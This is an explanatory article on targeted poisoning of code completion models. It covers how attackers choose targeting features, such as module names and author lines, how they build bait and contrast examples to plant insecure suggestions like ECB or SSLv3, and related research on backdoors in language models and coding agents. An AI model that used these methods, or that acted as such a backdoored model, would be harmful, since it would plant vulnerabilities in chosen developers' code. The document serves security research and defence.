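# Targeted poisoning of code completion models against specific repositories or developers

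## Code completers and how training data can change their suggestions

A code completer is a language model that suggests the next piece of code based on the code before it. It is usually built into a programmer's editor, where it shows a short list of continuations or a greyed-out line that the programmer can accept with one key. Companies train these models on large amounts of public code, most of it written by strangers. This makes data poisoning possible, in which an attacker adds crafted files to the training data so that the trained model suggests code the attacker chose, such as an insecure encryption setting.

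In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model suggest insecure code only in files from one repository (a project's store of code), developer or organisation, and behave normally for everyone else. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, was the first paper to demonstrate this, using models that are small by today's standards.

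### How a completer ranks its suggestions

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a name, a bracket or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

These probabilities add up to one. To suggest more than one token, the software appends a likely token to the text and runs the model again on the result.

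Code editors offered completion long before they had language models. When a programmer typed a dot after a module's name, the editor used static analysis (inspecting a program without running it) to list everything that could legally follow, in alphabetical order. These lists were tedious to search for large modules. *Pythia* (Svyatkovskiy, Zhao et al., 2019) describes how Microsoft moved from them to statistical ranking. The simplest ranking puts the most frequently used methods first. A better one also considers the preceding calls. For example, after code checked that a file existed and then deleted it, more than a fifth of the next calls to Python's two file-handling modules were renames or moves, even though those modules have over thirty methods for manipulating files.

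Pythia, the system they built, does the same thing with a neural network and a much longer stretch of context. For a code snippet $C$ it looks for the most probable method $m$:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m P(m \mid C)$$

The Pythia team used 2,700 of the most-starred Python projects on GitHub, which contained over 15.8 million method calls. In 92% of test cases, Pythia's first five suggestions included the method the developer had written. Microsoft shipped the system in its IntelliCode extension.

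Training a model like this needs no human labelling, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next in the file. The training program compares the model's prediction with that token, then adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make the token more probable. Formally, training reduces the sum of $-\log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ over the whole corpus. This sum does not measure whether the code is safe. If most files that set up a cipher choose one encryption mode, the model will favour that mode. If files that import a certain module tend to choose a different mode, the model can also learn to favour that one after the import. This ordinary behaviour is useful because it lets a completer pick up the habits of a library or project, but targeted poisoning relies on it too.

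### What the attacker controls

In data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the files in the training corpus, while trusted parties control the training code and the finished model. Schuster and colleagues consider this a much broader opening than tampering with the code or model, because a completer learns from thousands of repositories and every owner can change their own files. Model builders often select repositories by their GitHub stars, but this is weak protection because fake accounts can inflate the count. In the archive that the study used, as few as 600 stars put a Python project among the top 5,000.

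In weight poisoning, which the 2021 study calls "model poisoning", the attacker obtains a trained model and changes it directly by further training, without touching the corpus. This requires a position in the supply chain, such as control of a cloud server where training happens, of the editor plugin that carries the model, or of an outside firm that supplies it. The attacker has more power than one who poisons the corpus, because they also choose the training objective. They may also be harder to catch. A reviewer can trace a suspicious line of source code to the person who committed it, but weights are a large set of numbers that change with each round of training, and source-control systems typically keep no history of them.

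The study assumes the attacker has a large collection of popular code and, for a targeted attack, a sample of the target's files. It does not assume the attacker knows the model's exact architecture. The attacker can easily learn basic facts, such as whether the completer takes comments into account, by using the product.

Neither kind of poisoning gives the attacker access to the model in use, so they cannot see what the victim types or add anything to the victim's files. Most backdoor attacks on machine learning assume some access of this kind. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by what the attacker controls. A backdoor attack ordinarily requires control of both the training data and the testing data, meaning the inputs that reach the finished model. The first such attack, BadNets in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after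 which the classifier mislabelled any image with the patch. Someone still had to add the patch to the image being classified. This is easy to do with a malware classifier, because the attacker writes the file that the classifier will inspect.

The attacker doesn't control what the victim types, so whatever activates the bad suggestion must already be in code the victim wrote. This includes the trigger context, the place in the code where the programmer makes the security choice, such as a call that sets up a cipher and specifies its mode. A targeted attack also needs a targeting feature, a piece of text that is common in the target's files and rare elsewhere, such as the name of the project's own module. The attacker therefore can't invent a convenient secret pattern, but the victim's file contains nothing foreign that a careful colleague might notice.

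### The three baits

The bait is the insecure completion that the attacker wants the model to suggest. Schuster and colleagues chose three baits that would look plausible to a programmer and create a serious vulnerability if accepted.

- **ECB encryption mode.** ECB encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks of the message produce identical blocks of ciphertext and the pattern of repetition stays visible.
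- **The SSLv3 protocol.** SSLv3 is an obsolete way of securing network connections, with flaws that let an attacker positioned between the two ends steal web credentials and other secrets.
- **Too few iterations in password-based encryption.** Software derives the key by running a hash function over the password many times, and a low count makes it cheap for an attacker to try one password after another.

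The study sets the minimum for the last of these at 1,000 iterations, a figure from 2010 guidance that is low by current standards.

Programmers already make all three mistakes without a code completer. SSLv3 is particularly easy to choose by accident because Python's constant for it, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, looks almost the same as `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the most common choice in the repositories the study examined. Despite its name, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` does not allow SSLv2 or SSLv3. Some of Python's own client functions used SSLv3 by default until 2016, so it is common in old code. A programmer who sees it at the top of the list of suggestions has little reason to question it.

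Each bait has an "anti-bait", the study's term for a secure completion at the same place in the code. For ECB, this is another mode called CBC. A completer that suggests CBC avoids one known error, but the rest of the encryption code can still be wrong. Two of the real projects in the study already used CBC, and both misused it. One had a fixed starting value written into the code, and the other may have been open to an attack on the way it padded messages.

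### The two systems

The study attacked two completers for Python, one from each of the main approaches of the time. The first, a reconstruction of Pythia, is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. Its input is the program's syntax tree, flattened into a sequence. The tree records how statements, calls and names nest inside one another, but it leaves out comments. Pythia predicts only attributes, the names that come after a dot. Encryption modes and protocol versions are attributes, but the third bait, an iteration count, is a number inside a function call, so Pythia cannot learn it.

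The second system used GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI with over 100 million parameters. GPT-2 is a transformer, which means it weighs earlier tokens by their relevance to the token it is predicting. It takes raw text, including comments, and can predict any token. An author's name in a comment at the top of a file can therefore influence GPT-2, but it has no effect on Pythia. Both models base their suggestions only on the code before the cursor.

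Schuster and colleagues trained a reconstructed Pythia and GPT-2 on 2,800 popular repositories and kept 600 others for validation and testing. Before any poisoning, Pythia's first five suggestions included the attribute the developer had chosen 88.5% of the time, and its first suggestion matched 60.4% of the time. The figures for GPT-2 were 92.7% and 68.1%. Microsoft reported higher figures for its own Pythia, 92% and 71%, probably because it had better static analysis for ruling out impossible completions.

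### Reading a list of suggestions

One of the study's test cases was NetEase, a small open-source program that downloads music from a streaming service and encrypts its requests. At the point where the code chooses an encryption mode, the clean GPT-2 model gave this list:

| Rank | Suggestion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBC | 92.9% |
| 2 | ECB | 3.8% |
| 3 | CTR | 1.7% |
| 4 | CFB | 1.0% |
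| 5 | OFB | 0.6% |

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to a suggestion. These experiments first used static analysis to remove completions that could not legally follow, then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. If the legal completions had originally held half of the total probability, rescaling would have doubled each figure. The 3.8% for ECB is therefore its share of the probability given to legal completions.

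A completion's top-1 rate is how often the model ranks it first across many places in the code, and its top-5 rate is how often it appears among the first five suggestions. If a model fills in the encryption mode in ten files and ranks ECB first in three of them and among the first five in all ten, ECB has a top-1 rate of 30% and a top-5 rate of 100%. In the study's larger test, the clean GPT-2 model never ranked ECB first, but it listed ECB among its first five suggestions in every file because there are few encryption modes to choose from. A top-5 rate of 100% for ECB on that model after an attack is therefore no evidence that the attack had any effect. The top-1 rate and the confidence are better measures.

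An untargeted attack aims to make the model more likely to suggest the bait wherever the trigger context occurs, in anybody's code. A targeted attack against NetEase aims to make the model suggest ECB first in that project's files (as it did after weight poisoning) while still suggesting CBC first everywhere else. Judging a targeted attack therefore requires measurements both inside and outside the target. Leakage occurs when the poisoning also makes the bait appear in outside files. Some security literature uses "targeted" differently. NIST, for example, uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change a model's output on a small number of chosen samples, whoever they belong to.

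All of these figures describe the model's suggestions. A vulnerability enters the program only when the programmer accepts an insecure suggestion, and the 2021 experiments did not include programmers.

### From completion to agents

Looking at a suggestion and deciding whether to accept it has become less typical of how developers use AI. In March 2025 the code editor Cursor had 2.5 times as many users of tab completion as of agents, according to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026). By April 2026 it had twice as many users of agents as of tab completion. A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model its context and tools and runs its actions. *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains that an agent can turn a task description into a complete set of proposed changes. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent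 in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of agents in about 72% of recently created GitHub projects, against 26% of older ones, in a sample that leaves out very small and unnoticed projects. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked with coding agents.

Like a code completer, a coding agent's model generates code one token at a time, using probabilities learned from text that other people wrote. But the agent's harness may give the model many files and the output of commands, so there is more text that could trigger an insecure pattern the model learned in training. The agent also often writes its choice of encryption mode straight into the file instead of showing the developer a list of suggestions, so the developer may first see that choice when reviewing a change of several hundred lines.

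## How a repository or developer is recognised from its text

A code completion model can distinguish one project's files from another's only by the text in and around them. A targeted attack therefore depends on finding good targeting features, meaning text that identifies the target's files. Schuster and colleagues gave examples for a repository, a company and a developer. Files in the sqlparse repository import a module named `sqlparse`, Google's files carry a Google copyright notice, and one open-source developer signs his files with his name and email address.

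### Choosing the features

Two numbers describe how well a set of features $S$ picks out a target. Coverage is the share of the target's files $T$ that contain at least one of the features:

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \frac{|\{f \in T : f \text{ contains a feature in } S\}|}{|T|}$$

The false-positive rate is the same fraction for a sample of files from other projects. An attacker wants high coverage and few false positives, but adding a feature to the set can raise either number and never lower it. The word `self` covers nearly every file in a typical Python project, so it is useless for telling the target from other projects. A line that occurs in only one of the target's files, and nowhere else, has no false positives but covers only that file.

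A feature must also appear above the cursor to affect the suggestion, so the 2021 study looked for features only near the top of files, where programmers put imports, copyright notices and author lines.

To find text that identifies a target, the study first collected candidates from the target's files. These were names that programmers had chosen for modules, methods or variables, and short runs of complete lines, which the study calls code spans. For Pythia, which ignores comments, the study left out comment lines. It then compared the candidates with randomly chosen files from other projects and discarded any that occurred in even one of them.

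The method first picks the remaining candidate feature that covers the most files. It then repeatedly adds the feature that covers the most uncovered files, and stops when another feature would add little coverage. Suppose a project has ten files. Feature A occurs in six of them, feature B in five (four of which also contain A), and feature C in three that A misses. The method picks A first and then C, because C adds three new files and B adds only one. Together, A and C cover nine of the ten files.

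Schuster and colleagues also tried using a decision tree to find combinations of features that identify a target. This more elaborate method did no better on their repositories, so they kept the simpler one.

### How many repositories have a clear signature

The team ran this selection on more than 200 repositories from their test set, each with over ten files. The median repository had 35 files. The table gives the share of repositories in which three features covered more than half of the files.

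| Text the completer can use | Names and code spans | Code spans only |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments (Pythia) | 50% | about 30% |
| Code with comments (GPT-2) | 60% | about 40% |

Names help identify a project because its own module name appears in many different import lines, whereas a code span has to match exactly. The study measured code spans separately because the model may memorise the specific lines where it saw a name and fail to react to the name in a new line, which is a drawback for the attacker.

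These figures are more modest than the very high coverage that the paper's main text describes for most repositories. In 40% to 50% of repositories, three features of any kind covered no more than half the files. The attack experiments used only targets for which at most three features covered at least 75% of the files and occurred in fewer than 5% of files elsewhere. Their results therefore apply to projects with a clear signature, which many projects don't have.

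To measure false positives, the team drew 1,000 files from other repositories and counted how many contained any of the target's features. The rate was almost always below 1%. However, the files came from a test set of only 300 repositories, so many came from the same projects, and 1,000 files are too few to reliably detect features that occur in one file in several thousand. The sample could easily miss the few projects most likely to share a target's text, such as its copies.

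### Three examples

vj4 is a platform for programming contests. Two module names, `vj4` and `vj4.util`, cover 77% of its files because most of them import one or the other. A poisoned completer would have no way to recognise the remaining 23% from these features.

Sugar Tensor, a library that simplifies the syntax of the machine learning framework TensorFlow, can be recognised by a single feature, a line with the author's email address near the top of 92% of its files. None of the 1,000 outside files matched the features of either project. But Sugar Tensor's feature identifies the author as much as the repository, so it would also match any other project that he signs in the same way.

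The third example contains no name at all. basicRAT is a small program for controlling a computer remotely, intended for research, which encrypts its traffic with the AES cipher. The study's method found that its files begin with a line declaring the text encoding, followed by a particular arrangement of blank space and an empty comment. About 10% of the files in the training corpus had the encoding line, but only 0.1% of randomly sampled repositories and files had the whole pattern. For the attack to affect an outside file, the file must also choose an AES encryption mode, and only 2% of repositories contained code that did. Schuster and colleagues multiplied the two rates:

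$$0.001 \times 0.02 = 0.00002$$

This gives about 2 outside files for every 100,000 repositories, while basicRAT itself sets the mode in only one module. GitHub hosted more than 100 million repositories by 2020, according to *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020), so about 2,000 outside files would match if the same rates held across the whole site. They probably don't hold, since they come from popular Python projects, but the calculation shows how a very selective feature can still match more files outside the target than inside it.

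### Copies, forks and libraries

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the pattern and the choice of an AES mode are independent, but they always occur together in copies of basicRAT. Such copies exist. The study's reference credits the program to one GitHub user but links to a copy in another user's account.

Forks, the copies that developers make of a repository to change it independently, cause the same problem. A fork usually keeps the original's module names and file headers, so a completer that recognises the original will generally recognise the fork too. Forks can also distort feature selection. If a file from a fork lands in the comparison sample, the method discards the project's own name as too common. If none does, the method keeps the name, but the measured false-positive rate doesn't account for the fork.

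Copying is common enough to matter. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* cites earlier findings that up to 20% of methods in open-source Java projects may come from elsewhere, that 6% of Java projects are complete clones of others, and that 14% consist mostly of cloned code. Nobody has published equivalent figures for the Python features in the 2021 study.

The standard wording of a popular licence header appears in so many projects that the comparison sample would normally eliminate it. The line naming the copyright holder is more distinctive, but open-source licences generally require anyone who copies a file to keep that line. A feature based on a company's copyright notice would therefore also match outside projects that have copied the company's files.

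Libraries are also hard to single out by their import lines, because programs that use them contain similar lines. The study does not discuss this difficulty. One of its targets was Remi, a library for building graphical interfaces for web applications, and the feature was the line that imports it. The file the study used to demonstrate the attack was one of Remi's usage examples, which is the sort of code a user of the library would write. The same applies to `import sqlparse`. A module name identifies the repository of an application such as vj4, which other projects have little reason to import, but a library's name also matches the code of everyone who depends on it, which an attacker might well prefer.

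### Code that does not exist yet

Schuster and colleagues extracted features from a target's files and then measured coverage on the same files. A real attacker would have an older version of the project, because the victim has not yet written the code to be completed. The team acknowledged this and argued that the features would persist in later versions, since each one typically identified dozens of a repository's files.

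The argument is reasonable for a module name. Developers seldom rename a project's central module because they would have to change every file that imports it. The argument is weaker for basicRAT's pattern. Python 3 assumes UTF-8 by default, so new files do not need the encoding line, and an automatic formatter might change the blank space around it. An author line appears in a new file only if the person creating the file copies it. The study did not measure how much coverage falls over time, which it could have done by taking features from an old snapshot of each repository and checking them against files added later.

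The paper also didn't measure coverage for developers or companies, although it named both as possible targets. The figures for repositories don't apply to them, because both are harder to define than a repository. An author line names the person who started a file, and it usually stays there when somebody else edits the file. The same developer may sign files in a personal project and leave them unsigned at work. Companies have many repositories with different conventions, and the attacker may be able to see only the public ones.

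### What current completers receive

Current completers often get much more text than the 2021 systems did, both in training and in use.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an open family of code models trained on data that sometimes includes the repository's name and file paths. The developers put these before the code with only 50% probability, so that the model would also work without them. They also grouped files from the same repository, whereas the first StarCoder was trained on files joined at random. A model trained on whole repositories can learn that a name in one file is relevant to a choice in another. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) report in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion* that this grouping is now common, though they found that training on single files remains highly effective.

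Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, describe a production completer that JetBrains built for its code editors. Mellum has 4 billion parameters and learned to fill in a gap using the code on both sides of it, so a feature below the cursor can now count. The editor also adds material from elsewhere in the project. One method splits nearby files into overlapping chunks and selects those that most resemble the code around the cursor. It scores two pieces of code, $x$ and $y$, by the overlap between their sets of tokens, $C_x$ and $C_y$:

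$$\text{IoU}(x, y) = \frac{|C_x \cap C_y|}{|C_x \cup C_y|}$$

If two chunks each have 30 distinct tokens and share 20 of them, they score 20/40, or 0.5. When the programmer is setting up a cipher, this method favours other code in the project that sets up ciphers. That code may well use the project's own names, but it is less likely to include the copyright notice from the top of its file. Mellum can take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, which also limits how much text can be included.

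GitHub (2023) explained that its Copilot assistant processes all the files open in the editor, a technique it calls "neighboring tabs". GitHub's *Understanding Copilot Context* also lists project configuration files and the overall organisation of the repository as context. In Visual Studio, Microsoft's Copilot Chat builds an index of the codebase, which it can search when a request needs more context. Microsoft's *How Copilot understands your workspace* lists tools that let a coding agent search text, list directories and read files, and for a small project the agent's context can hold the entire workspace.

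All this should make a repository easier to recognise. A file with no import or header may now be sent to the model alongside a dozen files that have them, so the 23% of vj4's files that had neither would no longer be safe just because they lack them. If a product passes the repository's name or path to the model, every file in the repository is labelled. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* shows that this happens in training, but whether it also happens in use depends on the product.

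More context can also cause false matches. A developer might have a file from the target open in another tab while working on something unrelated. Microsoft's agents can search GitHub repositories outside the current workspace, so text from the target could enter the context of someone who only looked up how it works. The 2021 false-positive figures don't include such cases because they count features inside single files.

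A model may also fail to use text that it receives. *Improving FIM Code Completions via Context & Curriculum Based Learning* (2024) found that small models often failed to predict the right completion even when the relevant context was in the prompt. An old-style feature a few lines above the cursor may therefore work better than a label thousands of tokens away. None of these sources tested poisoning, so how much the extra context helps an attacker is unknown. The context also contains more than code. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a backdoor that its developers could bind to one configuration of a coding agent's harness.

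Pavlichenko and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove personal information from Mellum's training data. Such a filter would probably catch an email address like the one in Sugar Tensor's author line, making it harder for an attacker to teach the model that feature through the corpus. A module name isn't personal information, so the filter should leave it in.

### Recognising a developer by style

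Researchers have long used developers' habits to work out who wrote a piece of code, a method called code stylometry. These habits include naming, layout, the choice between equivalent kinds of loop, and the way a programmer nests statements. They are harder to change than an author line is to delete.

In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) picked the author of a single small code fragment from 106 programmers about 73% of the time, and reached 99% when they pooled many fragments from the same account. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models for the task. The best model identified which of 66 people wrote a piece of C code from GitHub 96% of the time. On short solutions to programming puzzles by 198 people, the best accuracy was 74%. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of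 the code, and the researchers concluded that larger models need at least 200 tokens for a reliable answer. A completion model working in a long file would usually have that much.

These models are similar to code completers, and two of the seven, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, were built to generate code. So the text contains information about authorship that such models can learn to extract. But the seven were trained on labelled examples specifically to identify authors, and they only had to choose from a fixed list of known authors. Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, reviewed 47 studies and found that most of the field works this way and relies heavily on a few benchmark datasets. Recognition is harder in a targeted attack, because the completer must distinguish one developer from everybody else who might use it.

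*Authorship Attribution of Source Code* gives a stronger reason for doubt. In the usual benchmark, each author has their own project, so a model can score well by recognising the project. On 40 such Java projects, accuracy was about 98%. The researchers then tested IntelliJ IDEA, a large project with hundreds of contributors, and varied how far apart in the project's folders each developer's training and test code lay. Their neural network correctly identified 48% of the developers when the two could come from neighbouring folders, but only 22% when they had to come from distant parts of the project. The developers and code samples were the same in both cases, so over half of the network's success in the first case came from where in the project people worked.

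A developer's style also changes over time. When the same researchers trained models on a developer's older code and tested them on newer code, accuracy fell as the time gap grew, by more than a factor of three at the largest gap. They note that some of this drop could reflect changes in the project as a whole. Whatever the cause, it makes targeting harder for an attacker who has to learn a developer's habits months or years before the poisoned completer reaches that developer.

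The best evidence that some personal style survives comes from Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*. Using 21 years of changes to the Linux kernel, they trained a model to decide whether two changes had the same author, and tested it only on developers it had never encountered. Using the code alone, the model scored an AUC of 0.907, which means it would rate a random same-author pair as more alike than a random different-author pair about 91% of the time. Since all the changes were to the kernel, the model couldn't succeed by telling projects apart, though kernel developers often stick to one subsystem, which may have helped. The code in small changes carried little information about style. Commit messages were more revealing, but a completer won't have the message for a change that the developer is still writing.

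An AUC of 0.907 is useful for flagging suspicious changes for a reviewer, but style is much less selective than a module name that occurs in none of 1,000 outside files. A completion model that relied on style alone would probably miss the intended developer often and mistake many other developers for them.

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a code completion model to react to a particular developer's natural style. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that an unusual way of writing ordinary code can activate a backdoor, often with a success rate above 90%, so a model can tie bad behaviour to style without any literal marker. However, Ye and colleagues chose patterns that were rare and easy to learn, and put them into the code themselves. A real developer's habits are a loose mixture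 of tendencies, many of them shared with colleagues.

The growing use of AI may make that harder still. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) studied 32,000 C programs written by eight language models and found that a classifier could accurately identify which model had written a program. Code from an assistant thus has its own style, which is shared by everyone who uses that assistant. A developer who accepts a lot of it leaves less of their own style in the file, but the project's module names and headers remain.

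## How training ties an insecure suggestion to one target

In a targeted attack, the model should suggest the bait only where a trigger context and a targeting feature occur together. In terms of probabilities, the attacker wants

$$P(\text{bait} \mid \text{trigger context, feature}) \text{ to be high}$$

$$P(\text{bait} \mid \text{trigger context, no feature}) \text{ to be low}$$

An untargeted attack only has to make the model likely to suggest the bait after the trigger context, so every crafted example of that context can end in the bait. A targeted attack also needs examples from outside the target in which the same context does not end in the bait.

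### Three groups of examples

Schuster and colleagues used three groups of crafted examples. In the first, the file contains the targeting feature and the bait follows the trigger context. From these examples alone, a model could learn that ECB goes with the feature, or just that ECB is more common than it used to be.

The second group removes the ambiguity because its files contain the same kind of trigger context without the feature, followed by the secure alternative. Both groups come from the same underlying code, so the feature is the main clue to which completion comes next. Examples like these, which show normal behaviour when the activating condition is missing, are called contrast examples below.

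The third group contains ordinary uses of the module that the attack abuses, so that the model can still suggest the module's other attributes. Python's AES module, for instance, has attributes for the block size and the encryption modes. If the crafted files always followed the module's name with an encryption mode, the model might start suggesting a mode wherever a programmer typed that name. This group is unnecessary for the iteration-count bait, which is not a module attribute.

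The evidence that this group matters is mixed. Schuster and colleagues left it out of their targeted data poisoning of GPT-2. In the ECB attack, the share of the module's other attributes that the model ranked first fell from 21% to 0%. The SSLv3 attack also left out the group but did far less damage.

None of the three groups pairs the targeting feature with an ordinary use of the module. The study tested the module's other attributes in randomly chosen files, so it doesn't show how the attack affects suggestions for them in the target's files. A poisoned model might suggest ECB there even when the programmer wants the block size, and a developer on the targeted project might notice the error.

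### A counting example

Suppose a clean corpus has 100 trigger contexts, the bait follows 4 of them, and none of the files they appear in contains the targeting feature. An attacker adds 800 examples with the feature and the bait, and 800 without the feature that use the secure alternative. Suppose also that the model simply learns the frequencies in its training data.

The bait appears in all 800 places where the feature is present and in 4 of the 900 places where it is absent. A model that uses the feature can learn these two rates separately, while a model that ignores it can learn only the combined rate of 804 out of 1,700.

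| Model | Probability of the bait in the target | Probability of the bait elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 4% |
| Poisoned, uses the feature | 100% | 0.4% |
| Poisoned, ignores the feature | 47% | 47% |

The last row shows the extreme case of leakage. The model has learned that the bait is common but not when to suggest it, so every user gets the same insecure suggestions. If the attacker had added only the 800 bait examples, a model that ignored the feature would suggest the bait 89% of the time (804/900) for every user. The contrast examples thus limit the damage to other users even if the model never learns the condition, but they also weaken the attack on the target.

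They also give training a stronger push towards the feature. For the model that ignores the feature, the sum of $-\log P$ that training tries to reduce is, over these 1,700 places and with natural logarithms,

$$-804 \ln \frac{804}{1700} - 896 \ln \frac{896}{1700} \approx 1176$$

For the model that uses it, the 800 places in the target add nothing, and the rest add

$$-4 \ln \frac{4}{900} - 896 \ln \frac{896}{900} \approx 26$$

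Using the feature therefore reduces the sum by about 1,150. Without the 800 secure contrast examples, using it reduces the sum from 306 to 17, a difference of 289. The contrast examples thus make the reduction about four times as large.

Real models usually end up somewhere between the last two rows of the table. Training changes the weights in small steps, and each bait example can make the bait more likely whenever the trigger context appears, with or without the feature. The contrast examples have to reverse that increase where the feature is absent. If they only partly succeed, the bait remains more likely outside the target, as happened when data poisoning raised GPT-2's confidence in ECB there from 8% to 32%.

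Comparing a model's output for the same file with and without the feature shows how much the model relies on it. In the example, the difference is almost 100 percentage points for the model that uses the feature and zero for the one that ignores it. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to separate a trigger's own effect from anything else in the input that favours the attacker's output.

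### Why other users can become safer

In the table's middle row, the probability of the bait outside the target falls from 4% to 0.4%, because the attacker has added 800 good examples to a corpus that had only 96. Schuster and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 after weight poisoning and called it "immunizing" the model against insecure suggestions in other repositories. The poisoned model could therefore score higher than the clean one on a security test that uses unrelated code.

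The 800 secure examples help only with the choice under attack, and they help less when the clean corpus is larger. If the corpus had 10,000 trigger contexts, 400 of them with the bait, the examples would lower the bait's probability elsewhere only from 4% to 3.7% (400/10,800).

In that larger corpus, a model that ignored the feature would give the bait a probability of 1,200/11,600, or about 10%, instead of 47%. A model that used the feature would still give it 100% inside the target, because no clean file contains the feature. More clean data therefore weakens the poison's general effect but doesn't contradict the rule specific to the target. It even supports that rule, because each clean trigger context with a secure completion is another contrast example that the attacker didn't have to supply.

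### Why weight poisoning binds more tightly

In the 2021 experiments, weight poisoning confined the bait to the target much better than data poisoning did, probably in part because the attacker controlled the training objective. Schuster and colleagues trained the model directly on the intended answers, which were the bait in the first group, the secure alternative in the second and the correct attribute in the third. Every update therefore trained the model on one of the choices the attack depends on.

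An attacker who can only add files doesn't control how the model is trained on them. GPT-2 learns to predict every token in every file, so the encryption mode is one of hundreds of predictions in a crafted file, and the crafted files are a small part of the corpus. The model's developer also decides how many times training goes through the data and in what order.

Adding clean data may do little to weaken a poisoning attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to misbehave after a trigger phrase. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total.

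One explanation, from the counting example, is that clean data rarely contains the trigger phrase and so provides almost no evidence against the rule. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) report a consistent result in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, where they taught models to send users' questions to a server controlled by the attacker. Teaching a model to do this only after a certain phrase took less than a tenth as many poisoned examples as teaching it to do so every time. They suggest that the unconditional version has to overcome the model's habit of answering directly for every input, while the conditional version has to overcome it only for the few inputs that contain the phrase.

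If so, the lack of control over the objective is probably the bigger handicap for data poisoning. Results from Pythia offer some support for this. Pythia learns to predict only attributes, so its ordinary training is closer to what a weight poisoner would choose. When Schuster and colleagues poisoned the training data with the SSLv3 bait, Pythia confined the bait to the target much better than GPT-2 did. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the ECB attack on Pythia's training data barely worked. The study also used different mixes of examples for data poisoning and weight poisoning on GPT-2, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the objective.

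### What the model may learn instead

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the right completion in the crafted examples, whether or not the attacker intended it. When the targeting feature is a name, the model may memorise the lines that contain the name instead of learning the name itself. Schuster and colleagues checked for this by hand, giving poisoned models new files from the target where the name appeared in lines absent from the crafted examples. The models still suggested the bait. They don't report how many files they checked or how often the bait was the top suggestion, so the check shows that a model can recognise the name in new lines, but not how reliably.

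A model might also learn the shortcut of reacting to a feature only when it is near the trigger context. The two were close together in the crafted examples, but in a real file, an import at the top may be hundreds of lines above the code that sets up a cipher. A model that had learned this shortcut would pass a test on files like the crafted ones and fail in practice. The study's larger tests reduced this risk by placing the trigger context at a random point in each of the target's files. Weight poisoning still worked in most of GPT-2's test files, so the feature did not have to be close. However, the study did not report results by distance, and some of the failures may have come from files where the feature and the trigger context were far apart.

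Other code in the file can also outweigh the feature. basicRAT, one of the study's example targets, chooses an encryption mode twice, once to encrypt and once to decrypt. The two modes have to match, and GPT-2 generally suggests for the second whatever the programmer chose for the first. A developer who rejects ECB once is therefore likely to see CBC suggested from then on, so the attack depends mainly on the first choice in each file.

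A model can also learn to respond to the context around a trigger. *Kerkoporta* adds matched clean examples because a coding agent's model might otherwise react to any tool output instead of the trigger inside it.

### Which conditions a model learns cleanly

Newer experiments show that a feature's rarity alone does not make a condition selective. Lai and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, for each of nine trigger phrases. Long, formulaic phrases of the kind that introduce a task worked best. With these, the models misbehaved in 94% to 95% of cases when the phrase was present and in 0% to 18% when it was absent. With short medical phrases, such as "mmHg, pulse", the models misbehaved in 28% to 29% of cases when the phrase was absent. A model trained to misbehave unconditionally did so on 32% of the same kind of input, so the medical phrases had hardly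 restricted the behaviour.

Those medical phrases were rare in general web text, and some parts of the successful phrases were more common. Lai and colleagues think length matters more than rarity, but they left the cause open, and the phrases also differed in subject and in where they appeared. For code completers, a short module name might therefore tie an insecure suggestion to a project less precisely than a long header, even if both are unique to that project. Nobody seems to have tested this.

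Selectivity also depends on how easily the model can use the information that distinguishes the target. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made speech models misbehave when they heard one person's voice. As in the 2021 attack, the victim provides the trigger, here just by speaking. Retraining a model on that person's recordings with false transcripts was enough to teach it to output a fixed phrase, but the attack was more selective when the researchers used part of the same training budget to first teach the model to tell speakers apart.

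Code completion models already use module names to predict code, but they may not represent a developer's personal style in a convenient form, even though the information is in the text. This is another reason to expect style to be a harder target than a module name. Style is similar to a speaker's voice in speech recognition, where models learn to produce the same words whoever is speaking and so don't normally need the speaker's identity.

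Krčo and colleagues also found that leakage can vary greatly between kinds of input. Their contrast examples came from two collections of recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that takes audio directly, had a false-trigger rate of about 4% on other speakers from one of these collections. The rate averaged 26% on a third collection not used in training, though it varied widely between training runs, and was about 4% on a fourth. A targeted attack on a code completion model could likewise look selective in popular Python projects, which supplied the contrast examples in 2021, and leak more in unusual code.

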